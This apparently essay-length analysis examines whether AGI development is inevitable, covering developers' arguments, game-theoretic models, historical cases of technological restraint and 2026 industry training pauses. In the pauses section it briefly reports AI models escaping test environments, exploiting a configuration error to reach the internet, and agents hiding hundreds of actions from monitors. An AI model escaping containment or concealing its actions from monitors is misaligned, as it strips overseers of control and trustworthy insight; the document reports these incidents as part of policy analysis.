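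Soares makes almost the same objection, though he thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone and many of the ethics scholars think it is a myth. Both can agree that the letter assumes the point most in dispute. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, Soares complains that the phrase about AI's potential "bakes in the assumption that this is a grand good thing" in need of a little extra care. He says that if engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, it would be closed immediately.

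Mowshowitz defends the letter by arguing that fewer important people would have signed a more explicit one. A second, practical defence is that governments would need much the same inspections and agreements to enforce a slower pace as to enforce a halt, so people who want a halt gain something from a letter that only mentions pacing. But governments could set up those inspections and agreements without asking anyone whether AGI should be built.

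Amodei's first essay leaves a little more room for refusal. He writes that companies must pursue AI self-improvement "very carefully, if at all", which allows for them not to pursue it. He is less open to refusing AI in general. He says that society "must have a say in how this technology is used", which doesn't cover whether companies build it, and that slower progress would allow more time for public deliberation.

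The conduct of Amodei's own company makes this harder to overlook. Amodei argues that Anthropic can pull the rest of the industry towards safer practices, most effectively when it leads. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes this as racing to superintelligence to race to the top on safety, and considers it a poor trade-off because even Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate". He makes this criticism even though he largely shares Amodei's fears and welcomed the employees' letter.

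### Who would hold the brake?

Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, found that readers' interpretations of Amodei's September essay ranged from a marketing ploy before Anthropic's stock-market listing to a timid proposal for a technology that people should stop entirely. Critics of the industry mostly asked who would be in charge.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" and accepts that Amodei is sincere, but he thinks Amodei's plan amounts to letting the industry police itself. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because governments require it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, since they would sit beside Anthropic employees with the same skills. If they earned a fifth as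 much, he argues, they would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic. He expects a relationship like the one between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

Karpf is not quite fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In the same essay, Amodei called on governments to require other leading companies to accept evaluators, and in November he included embedded evaluators in his proposals for legislation. The point about money is harder to answer, because a law that put evaluators in every company would not make them independent unless it also settled who employed them and what they earned.

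Gebru made a broader accusation in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), saying that Musk, Altman and Amodei were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws. She called the result "regulatory capture". This is a reasonable worry about voluntary promises, but it applies less clearly to the employees' letter, whose signatories asked for government involvement. Still, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman saying that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording. That gives Gebru some support, because a company that helps to draft a request for its own restraint is likely to ask for restraints it can accept.

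Some signatories share the concern about who decides. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that decisions about the pace of progress should go through democratic processes rather than be left to individual labs. He added that this is impossible unless companies disclose what they are training, how they use it internally and how fast it is improving. Without that disclosure, a legislature would have to take the companies' word for how urgent the decisions are.

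A complete halt could exclude the public just as easily. A few governments could ban AGI on the advice of a few scientists, without consulting the nurses, artists and gig workers whom the ethics scholars want included in the decision. Those people might welcome the ban, but they would have no more power than before, and the same governments could lift it without asking them.

The Statement on Superintelligence deals with this better than any other text in the table. It makes scientific consensus and public support separate conditions for lifting the prohibition, so the ban would remain if every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public still did not want it. People could refuse for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as liking their work or distrusting the companies. Meeting both conditions would not oblige anyone to go ahead either. The public therefore gets to decide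 whether to build superintelligence, at least on paper.

But the condition is vague. The signatories do not say whether strong public support would be measured by an opinion poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature, which could easily produce different results. Nor do they say which public they mean. A majority of Americans might approve a system that most people elsewhere would reject, and everyone would have to live with it. Companies with billions at stake would also have good reason to spend some of that money on persuading the public. The term "buy-in" is a little unfortunate too, since managers tend to use it when they want staff to accept a plan they have already made.

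A one-sentence statement could hardly settle all this, and O'Sullivan's proposal for citizens' assemblies with real authority suggests one way to decide what it leaves open. A more serious limitation is that the statement covers superintelligence and does not mention AGI. A company could build a system that matched human experts at nearly everything, stop there, and comply with the prohibition without anyone having asked the public.

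## Developers who say AGI is coming regardless

The critics' charge fits several of the people now building AGI much better than it fits campaigners for a ban. The campaigners have to believe that people can prevent AGI, while these developers began with the opposite belief, that someone will build it whatever any one company or country does.

That premise is weaker than "nobody can stop it", since all the companies and countries might still stop together. Developers often move from one claim to the other without saying so.

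### The premise in the developers' own words

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied the same evening that the idea was probably worth a conversation. The exchange became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it.

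Altman's claim was about humanity as a whole, so it is the strong version, and he gave no argument for it. He promised that the project would "aggressively support" all regulation, so he did not think governments were powerless. But he did not ask whether they could help stop AI, and moved straight to the question of who should build it.

Anthropic makes the claim more carefully, as a conditional. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI models to behave, describes the company's strategy as a "calculated bet". The company reasons that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", safety-focused developers should be at the frontier rather than leave it to others. Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (2026) omitted the "if" and reported that Anthropic believes powerful AI is coming whatever any one company chooses. The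 reporter was probably right about what the company thinks, because few people would stake a company on a condition they doubted.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from data and computing power, and that its creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", or perhaps when people first controlled fire. He also argues that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. He sees no means of enforcement that could persuade those countries to stop.

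The remark about fire is a clear case of the naturalizing that critics object to. It also fits badly with Amodei's own policy of slowing autocracies down for a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. If governments can delay a technology by withholding a scarce component, the technology does not emerge by itself. Amodei adds that these countries would eventually make their own chips. That is a fair point about how long the delay could last, but it still depends on what governments do. On Fisher and Severini's reading, Suleyman mixes the same two kinds of reason in *The Coming Wave*.

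Effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, appeal only to nature when they argue that AGI is inevitable. Garrison Lovely notes in his newsletter Obsolete that they derive this inevitability from the second law of thermodynamics. But the second law also holds in places where nobody is building AGI, so it doesn't by itself show that AGI will be built.

### From a warning to a laboratory

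Fisher and Severini gave no example of a developer who had acted on the belief that AGI was inevitable. Altman's email is close to one, and some evidence suggests that warnings about superintelligence influenced it.

In *Superintelligence*, a bestseller published the year before, Bostrom argued that true AI might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*. Musk recommended the book, according to Wikipedia's *Nick Bostrom*. A reader commenting on *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*, a collection of the court documents, says that Altman had read it too and that both men met Bostrom in 2015. The comment is weak evidence that they met him, but the email is better evidence that Altman was worried, since he would hardly have considered whether anyone could stop AI if he saw no reason to stop it.

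Bostrom had also proposed a "common good principle" that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals (quoted in *Superintelligence 28*, part of an online reading group on his book). Altman's first plan was similar. A nonprofit would make the technology "belong to the world". Greg Brockman, another founder, hoped to enter the field as a neutral group and get people talking about humanity winning rather than any one company.

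Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* shows that in June 2015 Altman also proposed holding back a letter about regulation until the laboratory was under way, and that Musk agreed. Altman had a sensible tactical reason, since more people might support the letter by then, but he still put building the laboratory ahead of asking for constraints on it.

Competition soon changed the plan. OpenAI says it realised it would have to change its structure to raise the capital it needed. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that Musk wanted to make OpenAI part of Tesla, his car company, and wrote that even then its chance of becoming "a counterweight to Google" was small.

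In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Brockman, told Musk that OpenAI existed partly to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". All three feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create one, and this fear was a reason they had founded OpenAI as a rival to Google. Sutskever and Brockman also objected to the structure under negotiation, because it would have given Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

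Sutskever also admitted that he and Brockman had let the prospect of financial returns drive their decisions in the negotiation. The founders' motives were evidently mixed, and Altman may have chosen his argument to suit the reader, since his first email went to a rich man known to fear AI. The documents show that the founders used the danger of AI as a reason to build it, but not whether OpenAI would have existed without the warnings.

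Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says explicitly that a major reason the company exists is the need to do safety research on the most advanced systems. Each new laboratory founded on the premise that AGI was coming regardless also gave the existing ones another rival, which made the premise a little truer.

### Bostrom's conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, had already given the premise a more exact, philosophical form with the "technological completion conjecture". It holds that if scientific and technological development "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He did not think this required strong determinism, and wrote that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might come at another time or not at all.

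The conjecture assumes that neglecting a capability only delays it. People who do not pursue it directly may reach it by another route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make it so easy that "even a tiny effort" succeeds. Suppose governments banned AGI but let chips and algorithms improve. A project that once needed a power station might later need only a warehouse, and eventually only a garage, so the ban would have to become stricter just to stay as effective.

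Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. Some possible capability might be too difficult to reach however long people tried, or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though research in general continued. A successful permanent ban on AGI would be an example of the second. The conjecture therefore cannot prove that a permanent ban would fail, because anyone who accepts the conjecture has already assumed that the ban would fail.

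It also gives no date, and the developers' argument needs one. Altman's reasoning depended on Google or a similar company building AGI fairly soon. If others would not build AGI until 2200, a company that built it in 2030 would take away 170 years in which people might have learned to make it safe or decided not to build it. Bostrom adds that people who obtain a capability need not use it.

### "Someone less careful will"

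Lovely reports that people inside the laboratories commonly reason that if they don't build AGI, someone else will, and less responsibly. The steps of this replacement argument are as follows.

1. If we do not build AGI, someone else will.
2. They will be less careful than we would be.
3. If we build it, our care will make the outcome safer.
4. Our joining in will not add more danger than our care removes.
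5. Therefore we should build it.

To support the claim that AGI is coming regardless, a developer has to know what its rivals would do if it held back. Seeing them race now is not enough, because they may be racing partly against that developer.

Developers who claim they would be more careful than their rivals are poorly placed to make that comparison honestly. Altman thought somebody other than Google should go first, Sutskever and Brockman worried about Musk, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their own company, but they can't all have been the most careful. Developers also have to stay careful through years of competition, and OpenAI's original structure did not survive it.

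A careful developer that joins the race to AGI may not make it much safer. It can take care with its own systems, but the reckless developers are still racing and now have one more competitor. To make the race safer, it would have to win in a way that ended the race, or persuade the others to copy its precautions. Anthropic acknowledged a risk of joining in 2023, when it wrote that it must make every effort to avoid a situation in which safety-motivated research speeds up the deployment of dangerous technology.

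Some invented figures show how sure a developer must be that its rivals would build AGI anyway for the argument to hold. Suppose AGI has a 0.2 chance of causing disaster if the rivals build it and a 0.15 chance if the careful developer does. Suppose also, generously, that the careful developer is sure to succeed and that nobody builds another. If the rivals had a 0.6 chance of building AGI had the careful developer stayed out, the risk would have been 0.12 (0.6 × 0.2), and the careful developer has raised it to 0.15. Building reduces the risk only if the rivals' chance is above 0.75 (0.15 ÷ 0.2). A developer only slightly safer than its rivals would have to be almost certain that they would build AGI anyway.

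The developers' argument also works only if a careful builder would make AGI much safer than a careless one would. If AGI were safe in anybody's hands, it would hardly matter who built it. If it would kill everyone however careful the builder was, as MIRI thinks very likely, a careful developer would have no reason to build it.

### Two developers

A developer's belief in the first claim can help make it true. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to build AGI or hold back, without knowing what the other has decided. The figures are again invented, and higher is better.

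| A developer's payoff | If the other holds back | If the other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Builds | 2 | 1 |

Both developers do best if both hold back. But a developer who holds back while the other builds gets nothing, so each has to guess what the other will do. Let *p* be the chance that the other builds. Holding back is then worth 3(1 − *p*) on average, and building is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p* = 2 − *p*. Building is better only when *p* is above 0.5.

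If each developer puts that chance at 60 per cent, building is worth 1.4 and holding back 1.2. Both build, both end up with 1, and each can say that it was right about the other. If each puts the chance at 40 per cent, holding back is worth 1.8 and building 1.6, so both hold back and get 3. The technology and the rewards are the same in both cases. In this example, inevitability is a belief that confirms itself, and so is restraint. (Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt. Grace's arms-race model behaves similarly in its middle range.)

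If the payoff for building alone rises from 2 to 4, building is worth 4 − 3*p* and holding back 3 − 3*p*. Building is then better by exactly 1 whatever the developer believes, even if it is certain that the other will hold back. Both therefore build and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and persuading the developers that AGI is not inevitable will not change their choice.

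They need enforcement. A penalty of more than 1 for building would make holding back the better choice for both. If inspectors caught only half of those who built, the penalty would have to be more than 2.

Amodei's essay describes something like the second situation without a penalty. He writes that AI is worth trillions of dollars a year and is such a "glittering prize" that civilisation finds it hard to impose any restraint on it. But he thinks democracies could handle the race between their own companies with industry standards and regulation. On his account, then, the claim that nobody can stop AI depends mainly on authoritarian countries.

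It is also not enough to consider only two developers. If there were five rivals, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of building AGI, the chance that at least one would build it would be about 67 per cent. A developer could believe that each rival would probably hold back and still reasonably expect one of them to go ahead. This is the best argument for the premise, and a reason to want rules that cover every developer.

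What company leaders say affects both the payoffs and the beliefs. A leader who persuades rivals that AGI is dangerous makes building alone look less attractive, which could turn the second situation into the first. But if he adds that everyone will build it anyway, he raises their estimate of *p* and gives them a reason to hurry. Altman makes both points in a few lines of his email.

Anthropic's handling of the first Claude is a small example of roughly what one would expect from a developer willing to wait only as long as others did. The company trained the model in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to release Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company delayed only the release, not the training.

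### The developers' defence

In its 2023 statement, Anthropic said it might prefer AI progress slow enough to spread the transition over centuries, but that it had to prepare for what it expected rather than what it hoped for. That is sound advice for most people, who have little influence over the pace of AI progress, but it is less convincing from a company that is helping to drive that progress.

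Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, argues that humankind should refrain from making superintelligent machines unless they can be shown to be stable and obedient. He admits that the incentives to abandon all restraint will be strong, so he also wants a second plan. His pessimism about what people will do is close to Amodei's, but unlike Amodei, he prepares for such machines without starting a laboratory to build them.

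Anthropic's better defence is that some safety research requires the most advanced models. It argues that the most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that if future models are very dangerous, someone will need them to prove it. These are real reasons to study such models, though they would matter much less if nobody were building them. They can also become reasons to keep up with rivals. *The Checklist*, an essay written from inside Anthropic, says the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology, so it treats a shortage of computing power or a botched training run as a safety problem. On that view, every advance by a rival gives Anthropic a safety reason to catch up.

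Anthropic wrote that if safety turned out to be essentially unsolvable, "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems", and its job would be to give the world evidence of this and sound the alarm. It said that if the problem looked nearly that hard, the answer might be to halt AI progress while research continued. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's later claim that stopping is untenable, because an alarm is useful only if somebody can respond to it. Anthropic could reply that strong enough evidence would change what governments are able to do. That may well be true, but it would mean that AI's arrival depends on no such evidence appearing.

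A commenter on the LessWrong version of *On the Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz's response to Amodei, also raises a practical difficulty, asking how Amodei could find evidence that would make China stop. The commenter points out that in the *AI 2027* scenario, there is no misalignment to discover until developers have built a misaligned model. Anthropic concedes that the worst cases might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist.

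### Objections from people who share the fear

Some of the sharpest critics of the premise are at least as worried about AI as the developers are. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz finds Amodei's essay good in many respects, but objects that by allowing for only a slight moderation in pace, Amodei narrows the range of actions people will consider. He also thinks the essay is for readers who know the basics and will listen because of who wrote it. If so, Amodei is telling some of the people whose support could make a substantial slowdown possible that it is untenable.

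Lovely grants that powerful forces push people to build AGI, but says people can change those forces and have done so before. This answers Altman, who offered no reason for his "almost definitely not", more completely than it answers Amodei, who did give a reason. To refute Amodei, a critic would have to show how governments could make an agreement that rivals would keep.

Amodei's view of what is possible has since shifted. In another essay later in 2026, he writes that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had mostly asked for measures such as transparency laws and controls on chip exports. He says these were not enough but "have felt like all that was possible". He thinks the evidence of AI's power and risks has since become undeniable, and by September he was asking companies to slow down. The change is smaller than it looks, because in January he had already allowed for a slight moderation.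 But it came from new evidence and a different political mood, which suggests that his earlier judgement was more about politics than technology.

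## Can the building of AGI be stopped?

The critics, the campaigners and the developers all accept that people are trying to build AGI, but they disagree about whether anyone could stop them. Campaigners for a ban think governments could, and critics who make the choice claim need that to be true. Amodei doubts it, and in 2015 Altman did too. If the doubters are right, asking the public whether to build AGI would not affect whether it gets built.

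### How competition selects a technology

Dafoe has given the most developed reason to doubt that the building of AGI can be stopped. In a 2015 article on technological determinism, he proposed a mechanism called "military–economic adaptationism", in which military and economic competition limits the paths that technology and society can take.

The mechanism works even if machines have no will of their own. People adopt and refuse technologies for many reasons, including religion and vanity, and some of their decisions happen to make a country richer or better armed. Countries that decided otherwise lose wars, lose trade, or copy their rivals to avoid losing, so the technology eventually spreads everywhere without anyone planning it.

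Japan's rulers, for example, let gun-making stagnate during more than two centuries of peace and near-isolation. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army and navy. Japanese leaders made these decisions, but neglecting guns became much harder once foreign warships were in the bay.

Selection can work even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the world economy belongs to countries that adopt a technology and grow by 3 per cent a year, and the other half to countries that refuse it and grow by 1 per cent. After 50 years the adopters will have about 73 per cent of the world economy, and after a century about 88 per cent.

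Dafoe argues that determinists and their constructivist opponents, who stress how social groups shape technology, can both be right, depending mainly on the scale they study. Hunter's steamboats differed from river to river, so a historian of one river sees choices. But steam power still spread around the world, which looks closer to destiny to a historian of the whole century.

This argument is serious but fits AGI imperfectly. Selection among countries is slow, and the current race to build AGI has lasted little more than a decade. Companies can rise and fall that quickly, because investors and researchers can leave within months. Governments, however, are mostly reacting to a defeat they expect, not one they have suffered. As the two-developer example showed, such expectations can drive a race and can also change.

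Competition also favours only what helps the competitor, and a country gains nothing from an AGI it cannot control. Armies that choose ordinary weapons badly lose, and others learn from their mistake. If MIRI is right that superintelligence would kill everyone, no country would survive to learn from the mistake of building it.

The argument is weakest where rivals can coordinate. A country that holds back loses ground only if others go ahead, so a limit that binds all countries, and that each can verify, leaves their relative positions roughly unchanged. Dafoe himself seems to think something can be done, since he describes his work as looking for "levers for avoiding the risks" of AI.

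If he is right about competition, restraint should be hardest when the potential gains are large, the technology is useful in war, cheating is easy to hide, and many parties could cheat. Past attempts at restraint provide a rough test of this prediction.

### The record of restraint

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance and has collected cases of technological restraint, argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that history offers "a surprising array of cases" in which people delayed, abandoned or never built strategically promising technologies, even though many at the time thought them inevitable. He has described a list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need investigation. The list shows that people sometimes stop, but not how often, because someone collecting cases of restraint will naturally leave out failed attempts.

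It is also unclear how much weight old cases deserve. *No True Scotland*, an essay on surprising gaps in the technology of premodern societies, argues that such cases are some evidence that more paths are open than people naively assume. That seems reasonable for technology in general. But if Dafoe is right, unusual choices should last longest in societies that have little contact with rivals, and AI companies watch one another constantly.

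The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, a research group Katja Grace co-founded, applies a stricter test. A case counts only if someone had reason to expect substantial value from a technology and gave it up because of harms that would not fall directly on them. A company that drops a product because it loses money does not count. The first case studies covered geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers, often to test a vaccine. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes these as cases where people refrained, or at least hesitated, despite strong incentives.

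AGI should be easier to resist than these technologies in one respect, because its builders would suffer in any catastrophe too. If they believed in the danger, they would have the selfish reason to stop that Grace's arms-race model describes.

Geoengineering, meaning deliberately cooling the planet, comes closest to AGI in the money at stake. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that large countries and global organisations have resisted pursuing a technology worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. But most of that value would go to the rest of the world, and a country that paid for the cooling could not withhold it from others or charge them for it, whereas an AI company can sell subscriptions.

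### Cloning, gene splicing and germ weapons

Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, the only live lamb from 277 attempts. Dozens of countries have since outlawed human cloning, though the United States Congress debated a ban for years without passing one. In 2018 researchers in Shanghai announced that they had cloned two monkeys, so the technical obstacles have shrunk. Nobody has credibly shown that a cloned person exists.

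The restraint on human cloning has lasted for nearly thirty years, even though many laboratories could have tried it and a secret attempt would have been hard to detect. But cloning a baby offers no military advantage, few parents would pay for it, and most people found the idea repellent. The case shows that a great many people can hold back when hardly anyone gains by going first, whereas AI companies do stand to gain by it.

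The scientists who first spliced genes had more to gain. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to each experiment's risk, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

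People who want a pause on AI often cite Asilomar, but it is a better precedent for pacing development. The scientists stopped for a few months so that they could continue safely, then resumed. They also stopped before there was much of an industry. Genentech, the first big genetic engineering company, was founded only in 1976, by the venture capitalist Robert Swanson and the biochemist Herbert Boyer, who had himself signed the 1974 request. American regulators approved human insulin from modified bacteria in 1982. The laboratories were few, most of them depended on public grants, and their members knew one another. A funding agency could do a lot to enforce the rules by threatening to withhold money. That threat would not work on OpenAI, which does not depend on public grants.

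Asilomar also drew the complaint about who decides. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that the scientists had been making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments at its local universities and appointed a board of residents to study them. The residents recommended letting the work proceed under stricter rules than the national ones. Because they could have recommended against it, this is a small example of the kind of public decision that O'Sullivan and the ethics scholars want.

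Biological weapons are a harder test, because the competitors were armed states. President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling them, but had no inspection system. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, secretly expanded its programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

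The Soviet violation is strong evidence against trusting a treaty that nobody can check. But the Americans did not go back to stockpiling germs when they suspected cheating after Sverdlovsk, although a simple theory of competition would predict that they would. They could hold back partly because they had nuclear weapons, which made germs seem unnecessary as well as unreliable. A government that believed AGI would decide the next war might be less willing to hold back if it suspected a rival of running a secret programme.

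| Case | Expected profit | Military value | Ease of detecting a breach | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small | Almost none | Low | Many laboratories and perhaps some clinics |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Uncertain, but large later | Possible | Moderate, since scientists wanted to publish | A small community of researchers |
| Biological weapons | Almost none | Real but unreliable | Low, since vaccine plants offer cover | Many states |
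| AGI | Very large | Potentially decisive | High for the largest training runs, low for research on better methods | A handful of companies, and more as costs fall |

AGI is the most tempting of the four, both for investors and for armies. None of the successes in the table involved a technology that promised both large profits and military supremacy, so it is an exaggeration to say that humanity has done this before. Inspectors could, however, look for the buildings full of specialised chips needed to train the biggest models. These use so much electricity that they are hard to hide, and few organisations can afford them. Those advantages will fade if training becomes cheaper, as Bostrom's conjecture implies. A treaty would therefore be easiest to enforce early, when fewer people feel the need for one.

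### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have recently shown some restraint themselves. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment where the company was testing it. The pause was limited. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

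In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet.

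The pause was therefore useful, though outsiders still had to take a good deal on trust. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

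OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, at least for a time, because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This is better evidence of restraint than the training pauses, since the company already had the model and could have sold it.

Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is a clear example of what Dafoe describes, because the policy made the company's restraint depend on how closely its rivals were following.

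On 30 November, however, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he promised to extend the delay if the company was not satisfied by then. No incident had forced Anthropic to act, so the delay was a more deliberate choice than OpenAI's pauses.

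Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, posted the announcement to the forum LessWrong, where one commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have moved on to later stages anyway. Another replied that if the company were only pretending, somebody inside would probably expose it. Both guesses are reasonable, but a law with inspectors would make them unnecessary.

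### Within the lead

The pauses disprove the crudest kind of inevitability, the idea that the technology advances whatever people decide. Training stopped when managers told engineers to stop it, and it did not restart by itself.

These pauses are a much weaker test of Dafoe's argument, because a pause hurts a company's competitive position mainly when it lasts long enough for rivals to catch up. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, six weeks uses up about half its lead, and 11 days about an eighth. Nobody has yet tried a pause that would certainly give a rival the lead, and Anthropic's February policy suggests that Anthropic would not.

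The overall pace of progress has hardly slowed. WPXI reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The delay does not stop all progress, but even if it did so for six weeks, a year at the new speed would still produce about 1.8 times as much progress as a year at the old speed.

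Investors have not been discouraged either. On 19 November Anthropic completed the largest stock-market flotation on record, raising $81 billion, and its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. Shares rise for many reasons, so this does not show that investors like pauses, but it does make it harder to believe that they will ruin any company that waits a few weeks. They might react very differently to a company that announced it would never build AGI, since many of them have presumably bought shares in the hope that it will.

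Each company also decided for itself when to stop training, what counted as safe enough and when to resume. Training was always going to resume, because the pause was meant to make it safer. A lasting public decision would give those powers to someone else, and training might then never resume. The Cambridge residents had something like this authority over local gene splicing for a few months, but nobody outside OpenAI had it over the company's training in September.

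Amodei's proposals give some idea of how far a company will slow down on its own. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. For a law that would bind every company, Amodei suggests a possible wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long. One would expect this from a company that wants to slow down if its competitors must do the same, although a long wait may also be easier to propose than to carry out.

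OpenAI makes a similar complaint about acting alone. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company paused in September at a "real competitive cost" and does not know whether its rivals follow comparable standards. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may become, and raise those limits as safety improves. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control over the future.

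Altman's position has changed considerably since he told Musk that people could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. A company that is willing never to build superintelligence can no longer argue that it must build it because somebody else will. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's proposal does not say where the first limit would be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one did not.

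The proposed measure has problems too. OpenAI wants to rely partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower scores are better. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, but it specified what it banned.

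### Governments and the brakes

President Trump doesn't want to slow AI down. In late September, shortly after his summit with President Xi Jinping (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In November, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But he added that "we have to watch it".

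This is bad news for anyone who wants a halt, but it is not evidence that a halt is impossible. The president's refusal to slow development implies that there are ways to slow it. His position mostly shows that the American government is choosing to let companies go ahead. AI Now made a similar argument about earlier subsidies and the refusal to regulate.

The United States and China are at least talking. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House's announcement that the new dialogue would meet by November. The name is less dramatic than it sounds, because Trump and his officials use "superintelligence" for artificial intelligence in general. (The habit is unhelpful to anyone trying to prohibit superintelligence, since the government already talks as if it had some.)

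Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said that when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency as reporting that Xi also told Trump their countries should work together to keep AI "under human control".

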